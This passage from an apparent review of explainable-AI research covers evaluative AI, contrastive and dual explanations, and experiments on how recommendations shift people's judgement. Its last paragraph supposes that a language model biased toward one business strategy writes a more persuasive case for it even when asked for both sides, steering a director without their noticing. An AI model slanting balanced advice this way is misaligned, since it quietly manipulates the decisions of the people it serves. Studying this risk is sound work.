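*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), however, found no general preference for contrastive explanations among the laypeople it studied. Maruf and colleagues' result suggests that readers' expectations may explain some of the disagreement. A director who expected the model to recommend distinctive products may see little value in an explanation of why it didn't recommend low prices, even though that director may most need to hear the case for low prices.

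### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation itself is the problem. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

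Miller considers contrastive explanation a form of Bluster, because it gives only the strengths of the recommended option and the weaknesses of the others. He proposes systems that behave like Prudence and calls them evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion, and the system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three likely ones without choosing one. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry and itchiness as evidence against.

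A dual explanation gives the arguments for and against one answer, whereas an evaluative system does this for every option the user wants to consider. Miller argues that an evaluative system suits the way experts work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every possibility open did little better. The best decisions came from those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it.

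Miller acknowledges that weighing the evidence takes more mental effort than accepting a recommendation, and that people tend to dislike tools that require effort. They may also ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations. He therefore recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions made by people with enough time, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running case study in a clinic, likewise warns that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

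Miller and others put the idea to the test in an experiment with 302 people. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked them to judge whether houses in an American city would have a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, a statistical model calculated the weight of evidence for a price band:

$$W(b, f) = \log \frac{P(f \mid b)}{P(f \mid \text{not } b)}$$

Here $b$ is the price band and $f$ is the feature. Suppose 30% of high-priced houses have a fireplace, but only 10% of the others do. A fireplace then has a weight of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. The weight is negative for features that are rarer among high-priced houses and zero for those that are equally common in both groups.

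Participants judged 12 houses, and the model was right about six. When participants did not see the model's prediction, the researchers measured how often their judgments matched it.

| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| The same evidence, without the prediction | 58.8% | 54.2% |
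| Evidence for and against all three price bands | 75.6% | 53.3% |

People who saw evidence about all three bands agreed with far fewer wrong predictions than people who saw a recommendation, and with slightly fewer right ones. Their decisions were also slightly better on the Brier score, which accounts for how confident people were (0.27 against 0.29, where lower is better), and took no longer. People who saw only the evidence about the hidden prediction made the worst use of it, so hiding the prediction was not enough on its own.

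The experiment favoured evaluative AI in one respect, because the model was wrong half the time and relying on it less was bound to help. The model's accuracy also limited the quality of the evidence. The true price of one house was high, but nearly all the evidence pointed to a medium price and against a high one. Every participant whose reasons the researchers examined in a follow-up chose medium.

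*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. Some people worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

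Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides an important difference, which they measured with signal detection theory:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Z(H) + Z(F)\big]$$

$H$ is how often people say that a theme is present when it is, $F$ is how often they say so when it isn't, and $Z$ converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well people tell the two cases apart. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence they require before saying yes.

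Recommendations lowered the criterion by about 0.2, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation, so people said yes on less evidence. When people got no recommendation, their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and found no sign that knowing more about the task protected people from it.

Whether the shift is harmful depends on the starting point and the task. People working alone were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a criterion well above zero, so recommendations made them more balanced. The shift would still be a problem for a forensic analyst, whose false positives could lead to accusations against innocent people. It might be an advantage in a search for promising ideas, where a missed opportunity is worse than a false positive.

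The same formulas, applied to Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates, give a sensitivity of 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.54 with dual explanations and 0.57 with reasoning traces. The criterion was −0.19 with both the answer alone and dual explanations, but fell to −0.39 with traces. Both formats seem to have improved people's judgement, but the traces also made people more willing to accept the answer.

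Work on evaluative AI is still at an early stage. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing evaluative AI on formal models of argument, so that several AI systems could debate the options and users could contest individual claims. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a test with users.

### How far do these results apply to strategy?

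None of these experiments used managers or policy staff, and no published experiment seems to have given managers contrastive or dual explanations of strategic advice. The closest is the test of Aristotle. Like Miller's proposal, Aristotle leaves the conclusion to the user. It helped experienced managers but did not improve results on average.

The learning that Buçinca and colleagues found would also be less useful to a managing director. Their participants made 14 similar choices in a few minutes and used what they had learned straight away, but a firm may choose between low prices and distinctive products once in a decade. Buçinca and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to be most useful when there are many options and the foil is not obvious, whereas the director has only two options and named both.

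Dual explanations suit the director's question better, but they may lack the clues that helped readers in the fact-checking experiment. Those readers often found the wrong side by spotting a contradiction or a false statement. A case for low prices and a case for distinctive products can both be consistent and accurate. The director then has to judge which considerations matter more, which is the question they originally asked the model.

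Evidence about each option has a similar problem. Le and colleagues calculated their weights from the features and sale prices of more than 1,500 houses. There is no comparable record of firms' strategies with reliable measures of how well each strategy suited the firm that chose it. A language model can list "six designers" as strong evidence for distinctive products, but the word "strong" is then not based on a measured frequency.

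If the model favours differentiation for almost any firm, as Romasanta and colleagues found, it may also write a fuller and more persuasive case for distinctive products, even when the director asks for both sides. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the most common way to decide was to compare how convincing the two cases were. A director who did the same could choose the strategy the model would have recommended anyway, while feeling that the choice was independent.
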